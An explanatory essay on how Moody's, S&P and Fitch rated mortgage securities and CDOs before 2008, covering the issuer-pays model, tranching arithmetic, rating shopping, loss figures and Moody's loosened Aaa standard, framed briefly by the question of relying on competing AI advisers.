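# Credit Rating Agencies in 2008: How Competing Advisers Failed Together, and What It Means for AI Advisers

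## What is a credit rating, and who pays for it?

A credit rating is an opinion, given as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Credit rating agencies publish these grades. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Investors, banks and regulators use their grades to decide which bonds are safe enough to hold and how much capital is needed to cover possible losses on them. Most of the agencies' income comes from issuers, which are the companies, governments and investment banks that sell the debt and want it graded.

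In the years before 2008, the three agencies gave their top grade to thousands of securities whose payments came from American home loans, and in 2007 and 2008 they cut many of those grades. Many of the securities had grades from at least two agencies. The episode is therefore relevant to the idea that people who depend on expert advice are safer with several competing advisers than with one. People who consult rival AI models before a decision rely on the same idea.

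### What the grade means

A borrower knows more about its own finances than its lenders do, as Michael Barr, then an assistant secretary at the US Treasury, noted at an August 2009 hearing (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining Proposals to Enhance the Regulation of Credit Rating Agencies*, 2010). An investor who buys a small part of a bond issue cannot sensibly pay for a full investigation of the borrower, but an agency can do the work once for everybody. Ratings also give investors a single scale for comparing tens of thousands of securities (Becker and Milbourn, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, 2011).

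| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | Meaning, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong capacity to repay |
| AA | Aa | Very strong |
| A | A | Strong |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate, but bad conditions could weaken it |
| BB | Ba | Speculative, with major uncertainties |
| B | B | Able to pay now, vulnerable later |
| CCC | Caa | Able to pay only if conditions are good |
| CC, C | Ca | Very near default |
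| D | C | In default |

S&P adds a plus or minus sign to most of these letters and Moody's adds a 1, 2 or 3, so A+, A and A- are three separate steps, or notches. The ten notches from AAA down to BBB- make up "investment grade". Everything below is "speculative grade", or junk.

S&P Global Ratings (2009) describes its grades as relative rankings, not measures of absolute default probability. For companies, the ranking has held up well. Sheridan (2026), writing for an Australian bond broker, cites five-year default rates of 0.41% for A- bonds and 2.31% for BBB- bonds from S&P's latest default study. The corresponding figures for 2019 were 0.68% and 3.44%, so both rates have since fallen considerably, but the order is the same.

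The default rate for a given rating also differs between kinds of debt. In S&P Global's records up to 2024, 0.34% of AAA companies defaulted within five years, compared with 3.49% of AAA securities in structured finance, the industry's term for securities built from pools of loans. The structured finance rate is about ten times the rate for AAA companies, and higher than the rate for companies on the lowest notch of investment grade.

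Agencies also differ in what they grade. The probability of default is the chance that the borrower fails to pay as promised. Expected loss takes in the damage as well:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the money lost in a default

A secured bond with a 2% chance of default, whose holders would recover three quarters of their money in a default, has an expected loss of 0.5%. So does an unsecured bond with a 0.5% chance of default whose holders would recover nothing. An agency that grades by expected loss gives the two bonds the same rating, while an agency that grades by default probability rates the unsecured bond higher.

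Before the crisis, Moody's described its long-term ratings as measures of expected loss. S&P has stayed closer to default probability, and S&P Global Ratings (2025) calls a bond's rating an assessment of default risk that may also take recovery into account. The difference matters most for securities created from pools of loans, where a default can make holders of one security lose a few cents on the dollar and holders of another lose everything. Moody's committees grade such securities by expected loss but may now cap the grade, typically at three to five notches above what default probability alone would support, according to the agency's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023).

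### From the reader's money to the issuer's

John Moody began rating bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors in printed manuals. Investors paid for ratings for about sixty years, until the agencies began charging bond issuers instead in the early 1970s, as the economist Lawrence White recounts in a short history for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

The photocopier is the usual explanation for why agencies began charging issuers instead of investors. A rating is only a few characters long, so an investor who had not paid for the manual could get it from one who had. Economists call this free-riding, and cheap copying made it worse, according to the magazine Financial History (2015). An agency that charges the issuer can give the rating away.

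Photocopying gave the agencies a reason to seek a new source of income. Issuers had been getting ratings for free, and they must have agreed to pay because ratings were in demand. When the Penn Central railroad collapsed in 1970 with a large amount of short-term debt outstanding, the shock gave other borrowers a reason to pay for ratings that would reassure investors. US regulators had also kept banks out of speculative-grade bonds since the 1930s, so an issuer without a good rating lost a large class of buyers. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, since they all favored charging issuers at about the same time.

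Once rating agencies began charging issuers, investors got ratings free but were no longer the customers. Investors want accurate ratings, but Becker and Milbourn observe that issuers prefer favourable ones, because a better grade lowers the interest they must offer. On a $100 million bond, cutting the interest rate by half a percentage point saves the issuer $500,000 a year. Investors who pay for ratings also have interests of their own, and economists have since compared the accuracy of ratings under the two models. Charging issuers was very successful commercially. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to $2,259 million in 2007, about 17% a year.

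### Three firms and a government label

Moody's and S&P were the two established agencies. Fitch, which dates from 1913, was much smaller until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in banks, in 1997 and bought two more competitors in 2000. Becker and Milbourn found that in the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

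Newer firms have taken little market share from the three. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reports that the three accounted for 98.8% of all outstanding ratings at US-registered agencies in 2007 and 94.15% at the end of 2023 (SEC, 2025). S&P alone had half. Government bonds inflate these figures, however. The three had 67% of the ratings on asset-backed securities, the class that includes mortgage securities.

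This concentration is partly the result of a 1975 regulation. The SEC was revising its net capital rule, which sets how much capital a securities broker must hold, and wanted to use ratings to decide which bonds were risky. It had to specify whose ratings would count, since a broker might otherwise turn to a lenient agency. So it created a new label, "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO), and its staff judged that Moody's, S&P and Fitch qualified.

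The SEC never defined the label or explained how another agency might earn it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up the approach as "we know it when we see it". Only four more firms got the label over the next 25 years, and mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. White considers the label a significant barrier to entry, because a new agency without it had little to offer an issuer.

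Other regulators borrowed the label, and private investors wrote ratings into their own guidelines. Many pension funds and money market funds could hold only investment-grade securities, so such a fund could buy a bond rated BBB- but not one rated BB+, one notch lower. Under other rules, an insurer needed more capital for a bond with a lower rating. Ratings had these legal effects whether or not anyone believed them. S&P Global Ratings tells users not to rely on its ratings when making any investment decision, and says that it does not audit the information it receives.

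These rules treated different agencies' ratings as interchangeable, which was doubtful well before the crisis. In *Multiple ratings and credit standards*, a 1996 Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Cantor and Packer found that most agencies other than Moody's and S&P gave significantly higher ratings on average. Some people in the industry attributed this to selection, since issuers may have asked for a third rating only when they expected a better one. Cantor and Packer calculated that selection could explain at most half of the gap.

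Senator Richard Shelby, who had chaired the Banking Committee, complained at the 2009 hearing that the label had become an excuse for some investors to stop checking for themselves. White (2010), in *Markets*, argues that regulation had pushed the three agencies to the centre of the bond market, which virtually guaranteed that any mistakes they made would do serious damage.

### How a pool of home loans becomes a AAA bond

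The agencies made their mistakes in rating residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are very different from company bonds. An RMBS pays its holders from a pool of home loans. The arranger, usually an investment bank, buys the loans and sells claims on them in slices, called tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order.

Suppose the pool holds $100 million of loans, and the arranger divides it into a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. The bottom slice takes the first $5 million of losses and earns the highest interest. The middle slice takes the next $15 million, and the top slice loses money only if total losses exceed $20 million.

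| Loss on the pool | Bottom slice ($5m) | Middle slice ($15m) | Top slice ($80m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | loses $4m (80%) | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| 12% | loses $5m (all) | loses $7m (47%) | loses nothing |
| 25% | loses $5m (all) | loses $15m (all) | loses $5m (6%) |

If a slice starts to lose money when the pool's loss reaches *a* and has nothing left when it reaches *d*, then at a pool loss *L* between the two it has lost the fraction (*L* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*). For the middle slice, *a* is 5% and *d* is 20%, so it has lost 7/15 when the pool has lost 12%. The pool's loss is usually smaller than the share of it that defaults, because selling the repossessed houses recovers some of the money. If each sale recovers half of the loan, a 12% loss takes defaults on 24% of the pool.

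The top slice can deserve a AAA grade even if every loan in the pool is risky, provided that losses above 20% are extremely unlikely. The grade therefore depends on the estimate of how likely such losses are. A company comes to an agency with its finances more or less as they are, but an arranger can move the boundaries between slices until the agency's model gives the grade the arranger wants. Barr told the senators that such models could produce, and had produced, any desired probability of default.

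That left the middle slices, mostly graded BBB or A, which were hard to sell. A bad year for housing could wipe them out. Banks solved this with the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security that pays out of a pool of other debts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes the process in *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its 2011 report. Bankers bought middle slices from many mortgage pools, put them into a new pool and cut that into slices as well. The agencies gave most of the new securities a AAA grade.

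To continue the example, suppose a bank buys the middle slices of 20 such pools for a CDO, $300 million in all, and divides them in the same proportions: $15 million at the bottom, $45 million in the middle and $240 million at the top. The 20 original pools contain $2 billion of loans, and their top slices total $1.6 billion. Adding the CDO's top slice raises the amount of AAA securities from 80% of the loans to 92%.

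The justification was diversification. Suppose each middle slice has a 5% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. The CDO's top slice loses money only if at least five of the 20 middle slices fail. If the failures are independent, like separate rolls of a die, the chance of that is about 0.26%, or one in 390. If the slices all fail together, the chance is 5%, or one in 20. The top slice therefore looks nearly twenty times safer when failures are assumed to be independent.

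A national fall in house prices is the second kind of event. If each of the 20 pools loses 12%, the original top slices lose nothing, but each middle slice loses $7 million. The CDO therefore loses $140 million, which uses up its two lower slices and a third of its AAA slice. In this example, the CDO's AAA slice starts to lose money when losses on the home loans reach 8%, and it has nothing left at 20%. The original top slices, which would have carried the same AAA grade, still lose nothing at 20%.

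The real chains were longer. Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO that the Swiss bank UBS underwrote, bought part of an A-rated slice of a Citigroup mortgage security, along with junior slices of many other mortgage securities. At least half of what Kleros issued below AAA went into other CDOs. In time CDOs were buying "virtually all" of the BBB slices on the market, according to the Commission, so the demand that funded the mortgage business depended on the agencies' view of diversification. At least two agencies rated most of these deals, and their views "tended to be in sync".

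### Why more agencies seemed the answer

Before the crisis, agreement between two agencies looked reassuring, and critics commonly complained that the industry had too few firms. Becker and Milbourn describe a broad consensus among policymakers and regulators that more competition would improve ratings. Paul Schott Stevens, president of the Investment Company Institute, the trade body for American investment funds, told the Senate Banking Committee that "robust competition" was the best way to keep ratings reliable.

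One argument for this view was that a second agency would catch the errors of the first. If each of two agencies wrongly passes one bad security in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both will pass only one bad security in 400. A third opinion could settle disagreements. Until July 2005 the Lehman bond index, which many funds followed, classed a corporate bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P grades. From then on it also counted Fitch and took the middle grade of the three, so that no single agency could push a bond into junk. The one-in-400 figure holds only if the agencies do not share data, methods or blind spots.

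The other argument was that an agency paid by issuers still has an incentive to rate accurately. If it flatters its clients, it will sooner or later give high grades to bonds that default. Investors will then stop trusting its grades and demand more interest on the bonds that carry them. Its ratings will be worth little to issuers, who will take their business to a more reliable rival. On this account, issuers pay for an agency's credibility with investors, and competition punishes an agency that squanders it. The agencies described themselves in these terms. In June 2007 an analyst at the investment bank Bear Stearns reported S&P's claim that "reputation is more important than revenues".

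Delay weakens an agency's incentive to protect its reputation. The agency collects its fee at once, but defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so investors learn slowly which agency to trust. An agency also has less reason to protect its reputation if it expects rivals to take much of its future business anyway. Becker and Milbourn judged that theory gave no clear answer on whether competition improves ratings, and that the evidence for the push towards competition was far from established.

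Congress still acted on the consensus. Shelby had taken the industry's concentration and high profits as signs that it needed reform. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the SEC's unwritten test with clear standards for any agency that wanted the NRSRO label. The SEC adopted its rules under the act in June 2007. The number of NRSROs doubled over the following months, just as highly rated subprime securities began to fail.

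## How badly did the ratings of mortgage securities fail?

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States held that grade. In 2006, Moody's gave it to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day, and later downgraded 83% of them. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 residential mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007.

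How bad the failure looks depends on the measure. Downgrades show how far the agencies changed their minds, market prices show what investors would pay for the securities, and cash losses show how much money holders never got back. CDOs look disastrous by all three measures. The AAA slices of ordinary RMBS look terrible by downgrades and prices, but their cash losses look fairly small.

### The downgrades

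The first mass downgrades came in July 2007. On July 10, Moody's cut its ratings on 399 securities issued in 2006 and backed by subprime loans, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Two days later, S&P cut its ratings on 498 similar securities. Most of these were middle and lower slices, the kind that CDOs had been buying, so the CDOs were bound to run into trouble too, and Moody's began downgrading them in October.

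The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the downgrades in a 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities. Putting a security on watch warns that a downgrade may follow. By 2010 the agencies had cut more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime RMBS from 2006 and 2007 to junk.

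*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) used Moody's own database to track every structured finance security the agency rated. Moody's made 986 downgrades in 2006, 8,109 in 2007 and 36,880 in the first nine months of 2008. These figures include securities backed by other kinds of loans, but home loans backed 64% of the securities downgraded in 2007 and 2008.

The cuts also became deeper. The average downgrade was 2.5 notches in 2006 and 5.8 in 2008, and a fall of six notches takes a AAA security to A-. In November 2007 alone, Moody's cut 500 securities by more than ten notches. A cut that large takes a security from AAA, the safest grade, to BB or lower, which is junk, in one step. More than 11,000 of the downgrades affected securities rated AAA.

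An investor could reasonably expect a few AAA ratings to slip over the years. But when a bond drops ten notches at once, a pension fund allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds has no time to adjust, and it may have to sell while many other funds are selling the same thing.

### What the market would pay

The securities' prices fell along with their ratings. In July 2008 the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold CDO securities with a face value of $30.6 billion for $6.7 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. It lent the buyer about three quarters of the purchase price.

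Banks had to report such falls as losses even if they didn't sell the securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that by October 2008, Citigroup had written down its CDO holdings by $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG by $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch by $26.1 billion. CDOs of this kind accounted for 42% of all write-downs at financial institutions worldwide.

Prices in a panic like that of 2008 are a poor guide to what a security will eventually pay, because they reflect buyers' fear and sellers' desperation. But a low price can ruin a holder who has borrowed heavily, even if the security later pays in full. By one measure the Commission cites, some of the big investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets, so a fall of less than 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out such a bank.

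### What the holders lost

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig added up the payments on RMBS and found that those rated AAA had lost 2.3% of their principal on average by the end of 2013. AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well. They concluded that the misrating of AAA RMBS was modest.

This is hard to reconcile with the junk ratings on more than 90% of the recent subprime AAA securities. The mismatch arises partly because a small loss can cause a large downgrade. S&P grades mainly by the chance of default, so a security that will probably miss the last few cents of its principal counts as a probable default. The agencies may also have overcorrected after rating the securities far too high.

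The small average loss does not quite show that the original ratings were right, though. A loss of 2.3% is tiny for a security that the market had shunned, but large for a AAA security. AAA companies seldom default, and when one does, its lenders usually recover some of their money. The losses were also concentrated in a small share of the securities, so some holders lost far more than the average. Nobody knows what the average loss would have been without the bank rescues and the near-zero interest rates that followed.

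That argument can't be made for CDOs. In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012) identified 727 publicly traded CDOs built mainly from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, with a total value of $641 billion, and estimated that their holders would lose $420 billion of principal, or 65%. About 71% of that loss had already happened by March 2011. They estimated the rest largely from market prices, at which the assets still in the surviving CDOs were worth about 44 cents on the dollar. The table compares these losses with Ospina and Uhlig's figure for RMBS.

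| Security | Average loss of principal |
|---|---|
| AAA RMBS | 2.3% |
| CDO, senior AAA slice | 55% |
| CDO, junior AAA slice | 80% |
| CDO, slices below AAA | more than 90% |

At least half of the junior AAA slices lost everything. The later CDOs did worst, with those from 2007 losing 84% of their value, compared with 44% for those from 2004. But even the CDOs from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, so the ratings were already poor before the worst loans were made.

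RMBS and CDOs with the same grade fared so differently because they had similar cushions against losses but held different assets. On average, a AAA subprime RMBS lost money only after losses on the home loans passed 23%. A junior AAA slice of a CDO built from BBB securities had a slightly larger cushion of 25%. Those BBB securities, however, were worthless once losses on the home loans reached 8%, and if they all failed together, the CDO failed too. In early 2007 most analysts expected losses of 3% to 5% on subprime loans. Losses therefore had to reach roughly five to eight times the expected level before AAA RMBS lost money, but only 1.5 to 2.5 times that level to destroy the CDOs.

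CDO losses were also larger than the supply of bad securities would seem to allow, because banks created synthetic CDOs. These copy the payments of a security without owning it, so many CDOs could bet on the same one. Cordell and colleagues traced $64 billion of subprime BBB securities that became $140 billion of CDO assets. About 5,500 BBB securities appeared in CDOs some 37,000 times. Each of these bets had a winner and a loser, so part of the $420 billion in losses was a transfer from people who trusted the ratings to people who bet against the securities.

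### Did all three agencies fail?

The two official inquiries contain little about Fitch. The Commission used Moody's as its case study, and the Senate subcommittee examined only Moody's and S&P, as the trade newspaper Banker & Tradesman noted when the Senate report was released. The evidence that Fitch failed with the others is mostly statistical.

The best of these come from Cordell and colleagues, who compared losses on 1,840 AAA securities from their CDOs according to which agencies had rated them, allowing for the year of issue, the type of assets and the size of the cushion. Losses did not differ significantly between the 364 securities rated by all three agencies and the 1,306 rated by Moody's and S&P but not Fitch. A third rating therefore did not help investors judge which AAA securities would hold up. Securities rated only by Moody's and Fitch did worse, and those rated only by S&P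 did better, but these groups contained just 21 and 23 securities, too few to support a conclusion.

This comparison cannot isolate Fitch's own judgment, because Moody's and S&P were involved in nearly every deal. But Fitch gave AAA ratings to hundreds of securities that later failed about as badly as the rest.

Benmelech and Dlugosz did find a difference between agencies. In their sample of CDOs, securities rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, especially if that agency was S&P. This seems to conflict with the good record of S&P's 23 securities in the other study, but that study counted eventual losses at AAA, while Benmelech and Dlugosz counted early downgrades at every grade. Single ratings cannot explain much of the collapse, because more than 80% of the securities in their sample had ratings from two or three agencies.

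### The official verdicts

The Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that "this crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies". It argued that banks could not have sold the securities without high ratings, and that many investors relied on the ratings blindly or because regulations obliged them to. The reasons it listed for the breakdown at Moody's included faulty models, too few staff, and pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings.

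The Senate subcommittee's bipartisan inquiry reached much the same conclusion, naming inaccurate AAA ratings as a key cause of the crisis. The subcommittee also blamed the way the agencies corrected those ratings. It judged that the July 2007 downgrades did perhaps more than any other single event to set off the crisis, because they sent the value of mortgage securities plummeting and the market for them collapsed.

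Only six of the Commission's ten members endorsed its report. Three of the others, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, wrote a joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, which lists ten essential causes and includes mistaken ratings in the fourth. They agree that the agencies "substantially contributed to the creation of toxic financial assets", but put more of the blame on the supposedly sophisticated buyers who did not check the ratings for themselves.

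The dissenters mainly complain that the majority blamed too many things, and too many American ones. House prices also soared in Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland, some of which made little use of American-style mortgage securities. Large banks failed in several European countries, and some of those banks had made bets other than on American housing. The dissenters trace all this to cheap money from abroad and to investors who had come to accept too little reward for risk.

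Peter Wallison, of the American Enterprise Institute, dissented alone. According to a summary by R Street (2016), a think tank that favours free markets, he thought the biggest problem was too much government intervention. The majority had considered this explanation and rejected it. In its view, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies, had followed Wall Street into risky loans rather than led it there, and the securities they issued had largely kept their value.

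The European evidence is a problem for the claim that there would have been no crisis without the agencies, but much less of one for the narrower claim that the ratings were badly wrong, which the three joint dissenters accept.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies did not deny that the ratings had performed badly, but argued that almost nobody had foreseen the fall in house prices. When the heads of all three firms appeared before a House committee in October 2008, S&P's president, Deven Sharma, said that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Stephen Joynt of Fitch said that his firm had not foreseen how far and how fast the housing market would decline.

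This is partly true. In the summer of 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Treasury secretary Henry Paulson were still assuring the public that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. The banks that built the CDOs also believed in them, or they would hardly have kept so many. When Cordell and colleagues ranked 17 dealers by the losses on their CDOs, the four worst were Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS. All four lost billions themselves, often on the safest slices of their own deals.

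The Commission still rejected the defence. Risky lending had grown rapidly, house prices had risen unsustainably fast, and reports of predatory lending were widespread. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank saw the collapse coming and bet against subprime mortgages. Staff at Moody's and S&P had also warned about the mortgage market, in internal documents that the Senate subcommittee published.

Outside suppliers had data on the individual loans behind most of the securities, so Cordell and colleagues call it a myth that the dealers withheld the information analysts needed. Some analysts at the agencies and on Wall Street have made that claim. The data did have quality problems, which got worse as lending standards slipped.

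A deeper weakness of the defence is that it treats a rating as a forecast of what will probably happen. A AAA grade is supposed to mean that a security would survive events that hardly anybody expects. Few people expected house prices to fall across the country, which suggests such a fall was unlikely but does not justify leaving it out of the test.

The ratings could go wrong even while house prices were still rising. In 2005 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers tested new subprime securities against different rates of house price growth. They warned that the BBB slices were at risk of a downgrade if growth slowed to 5% a year. They judged that the cushions beneath those slices were about right if prices rose by between 5% and 8% a year for the whole life of the loans. The agencies kept giving AAA ratings to CDOs full of these slices for two more years.

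## How did competing for issuers' fees change what the agencies did?

An investment bank arranging a mortgage deal could find out what each rating agency thought of the deal before choosing which ones would rate it. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until April 2005, testified at an October 2008 hearing that a mortgage security generally needed two ratings to sell (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, 2009). There were three agencies, so a bank could leave out the strictest and still sell its securities.

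### How a bank obtained a rating

Suppose a bank has bought $1 billion of subprime loans and wants to turn them into RMBS. The Senate hearing exhibits for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* describe the usual steps. The bank sends an agency a data file on the loans, known as a loan tape, and an analyst feeds it into the agency's model (LEVELS at S&P, M3 at Moody's). The model compares details such as the borrowers' credit scores with the records of past mortgages, and estimates how many loans will end in foreclosure and how much the pool will lose. It then calculates how large a cushion each slice needs beneath it to earn a given grade.

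The analyst discussed the results with the bank, and the two sides often negotiated over how particular features of the deal would affect the ratings. A committee of analysts and managers then voted on the analyst's recommendation. If the committee agreed, the agency gave the ratings to the bank and published them. The whole process usually took two to six weeks.

A bank could work out much of a deal's design before it approached a rating agency. S&P sold its LEVELS model to lenders and investment banks, and Raiter testified that S&P promised buyers the same answers its own analysts got. Investors could buy the model too, which made the ratings more transparent. But the model also let a bank try different mixes of loans and slices until it found the cheapest one that would get the rating it wanted.

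Small differences between agencies' requirements could cost issuers a lot of money. Suppose one agency requires a 22% cushion beneath the AAA slice and a rival requires 20%. On a $1 billion deal, the stricter requirement moves $20 million of securities from AAA to a lower grade. If those securities pay one percentage point more in interest, the extra cost is $200,000 a year, or $1 million over five years. The agencies charged from $50,000 to more than $1 million to rate a deal, and $35,000 to $50,000 to monitor it, so the stricter agency could be more expensive for the issuer even if it waived its entire fee.

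If the agency would not change its position, the bank could change the loans or the slices, or go to a rival. The bank paid the full fee only if the agency issued the rating, so an agency that stood firm could lose most of the fee after doing most of the work. Moody's chief credit officer told the Senate investigators that this rating shopping was commonplace. In May 2004 an S&P employee reported that the firm had just lost "a huge Mizuho RMBS deal" to Moody's because S&P had asked for so much more credit support, meaning a bigger cushion. The employee wrote that it was too late to win that deal back, but that S&P needed to address the problem before the next ones.

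Bankers could also use a deal's timing to press for leniency. In February 2006 a Citigroup banker worried that a CDO already on offer to investors might fail S&P's new model. The banker was happy to comply if the deal passed, "but will ask for an exception" if it failed. In March 2007 a Deutsche Bank employee resisted changes from Moody's, arguing that the bank had already marketed the deal and Moody's had responded too late.

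The agencies rated some deals that their own staff expected to do badly. In April 2007 an S&P analyst complained that UBS was not cooperating over a CDO called Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1, and added, "Deals likely not to perform." S&P and Moody's both gave AAA ratings to the CDO's top four slices that month. Six months later both agencies downgraded the CDO, and it collapsed.

### The money and the clients

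The mortgage boom made rating very profitable. In *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, Levin (2010) put the three agencies' combined revenue at less than $3 billion in 2002 and more than $6 billion in 2007. Exhibits from the Senate subcommittee he chaired give more detail for the two largest firms.

| | 2002 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| S&P, revenue from all ratings | $517 million | $1,160 million (2007) |
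| S&P, revenue from structured finance | $184 million | $561 million (2007) |
| Moody's, revenue from RMBS and CDOs | $61 million | $208 million (2006) |
| S&P, RMBS deals rated | about 700 | more than 1,600 (2006) |
| S&P, CDO deals rated | about 80 | more than 340 (2006) |
| Moody's, RMBS deals rated | more than 500 | more than 1,200 (2006) |
| Moody's, CDO deals rated | 45 | 360 (2006) |

Structured finance supplied nearly 60% of the growth in S&P's ratings revenue over those five years. From 2000 to 2007 the agencies' operating margins averaged 53%, compared with 36% at Microsoft in 2007, so they could have afforded more analysts. SEC staff examined all three agencies and reported in July 2008 that hiring at two of them did not seem to have kept up with the growth in CDO deals (*SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS*). Two agencies had also issued ratings before resolving questions that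 came up during the analysis.

Most of this business came from a few banks. Twelve arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime RMBS deals in the SEC's sample, so an agency that offended one of them over a single deal risked losing many more. In an August 2004 email about changing the criteria for some CDOs because of "the ongoing threat of losing deals", an S&P employee wrote that if S&P lost the CDO, it would also lose the underlying business, "a self reinforcing loop". Two years later, another S&P employee thought colleagues had become so beholden to their top issuers that they had developed "a kind of Stockholm syndrome".

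Cases of a client buying a particular grade are harder to find. In the best-known possible case, from June 2007, a Moody's analyst told a Merrill Lynch banker that she could not complete a CDO rating until they had agreed on the fee. The banker accepted the fee on the assumption that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". The subcommittee's exhibit book originally left out Moody's reply. Levin corrected this at the hearing, saying that in a longer version of the exchange Moody's had told Merrill that its analysis was independent of any discussion of fees.

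That correction is a reason to treat all the emails with care. They are valuable because people wrote them before anyone was asking who had caused a crisis. But investigators picked them from millions of pages, and many are quoted as a line or two without the rest of the conversation. Testimony from former employees gives more context but depends on memory, and some witnesses had left on bad terms. The statements of fact in the agencies' settlements with the government are the safest evidence because the firms accepted them, although lawyers on both sides helped word them.

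### Moody's

Moody's was once proud of being hard to deal with. Jerome Fons, who worked there for 17 years, testified under oath in 2008 that until the late 1960s the firm often refused even to meet the companies it rated. By the mid-1990s, surveys had shown management how much the firm frustrated issuers, and management set out to make it friendlier. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000, and stock options then gave its managers a chance of large payoffs. Fons thought the people promoted after that were good at business but not necessarily the best analysts.

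Froeba (2010), a lawyer who spent ten years in Moody's CDO group, describes the same change more harshly in *Testimony of Mark Froeba before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*. He said that when he arrived in 1997, an analyst's worst fear was contributing to a wrong rating and damaging the firm's reputation, but when he left in 2007, it was being singled out for losing Moody's market share or upsetting a client.

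Much of Froeba's testimony concerns Brian Clarkson, whom Moody's put in charge of the mortgage group and later the CDO group as well. Froeba cites a 2008 Wall Street Journal article reporting that Clarkson quadrupled Moody's share of mortgage ratings by firing or transferring nearly all of the group's analysts and bringing in people willing to apply a new method. Clarkson told Froeba that he had fired the analysts for turning down work without consulting their managers. Froeba took this as a pretext and a warning to everyone else.

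Clarkson and a colleague also visited the big investment banks and invited them to name "problem" analysts. Froeba said that nobody seems to have lost a job directly because of these meetings, but that banks learned they could complain. Another former Moody's employee, Richard Michalek, testified to the Senate that banks could ask Moody's to keep particular analysts off their deals.

Froeba had reason to be bitter, since Moody's made him redundant a few weeks after a dispute over ratings. He then went to work for a firm that advises on CDOs. Some of his stories are also secondhand. He said a manager had replaced and then fired an analyst after a banker complained, which he had heard from the analyst and the replacement. The manager had testified under oath that she did not remember taking anyone off a deal for that reason. When junior staff complained in an internal survey that market share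 was taking priority over accuracy, Clarkson told them this was not at all the case. Froeba conceded that there had never been an explicit order to put market share first.

The emails do show that Moody's watched its market share closely, as he said. A December 2003 email put the CDO group's share at 96%, against a target of 95%. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs daily, an employee noted that its share of new deals had fallen from more than 98% to 94%, and asked whether this was cause for concern.

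Froeba's most useful example concerns European collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs that hold loans to companies. Many European companies had no public rating, so Moody's let the managers of these CLOs grade the loans with a model. It later decided the model was not accurate enough and had its own analysts estimate the grades instead. The analysts' grades were often much lower, which made it harder for the CLOs to get good ratings, and Moody's seems to have lost business. Its European team then changed the table that converts each loan's grade into a number for the CLO analysis, which in effect upgraded every one of those loans.

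Tests on ten CLOs in late 2007 found that the new table made most of the ratings one and a half to two notches too high. Froeba said Moody's kept using it, and that a manager explained to him, "Moody's has a business to run." In the United States, where Moody's faced much less competition for CLOs, it had refused a banker's request to use the new table. So Moody's applied a looser standard to the same kind of security where it had more competition. This is only one case, and Froeba inferred the motive, but it is stronger evidence than the stories about Clarkson's temper.

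### Moody's unpublished standard

Moody's accepted a similar but better documented story in 2017, in the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on its ratings. The firm had a published table that set the highest expected loss allowed for each grade. In March 2004 an internal memorandum warned that Moody's might not be able to compete for synthetic CDOs with its existing Aaa standard. The following month a committee allowed analysts to use a looser limit, the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and Aa1, the next grade down:

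looser limit = √(Aaa limit × Aa1 limit)

If the Aaa limit were an expected loss of $1 per $100,000 and the Aa1 limit were $10, the looser limit would be their geometric mean, about $3.16. A security could have more than three times the expected loss that the original limit allowed and still be rated Aaa. By 2005 Moody's was using the looser limit for ordinary CDOs too. In 2006 it also let its structured finance groups choose the arithmetic mean, which would be $5.50 in this example.

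The committee did have an analytical argument. In its minutes, it described the published Aaa limit as extraordinarily conservative compared with how rarely Aaa companies had defaulted, but also as "a serious business issue". If the committee had been confident in the analytical argument, it could have published the new limit and defended it. Instead it decided to make no formal announcement. Many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about the change, but Moody's did not tell the wider market.

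The change made a limited difference to the ratings. When Moody's removed the looser limit from its model in 2010, it told users that the results had become about half a notch more conservative at the Aaa level, which is too small a difference to explain why so many CDOs fell from Aaa to junk.

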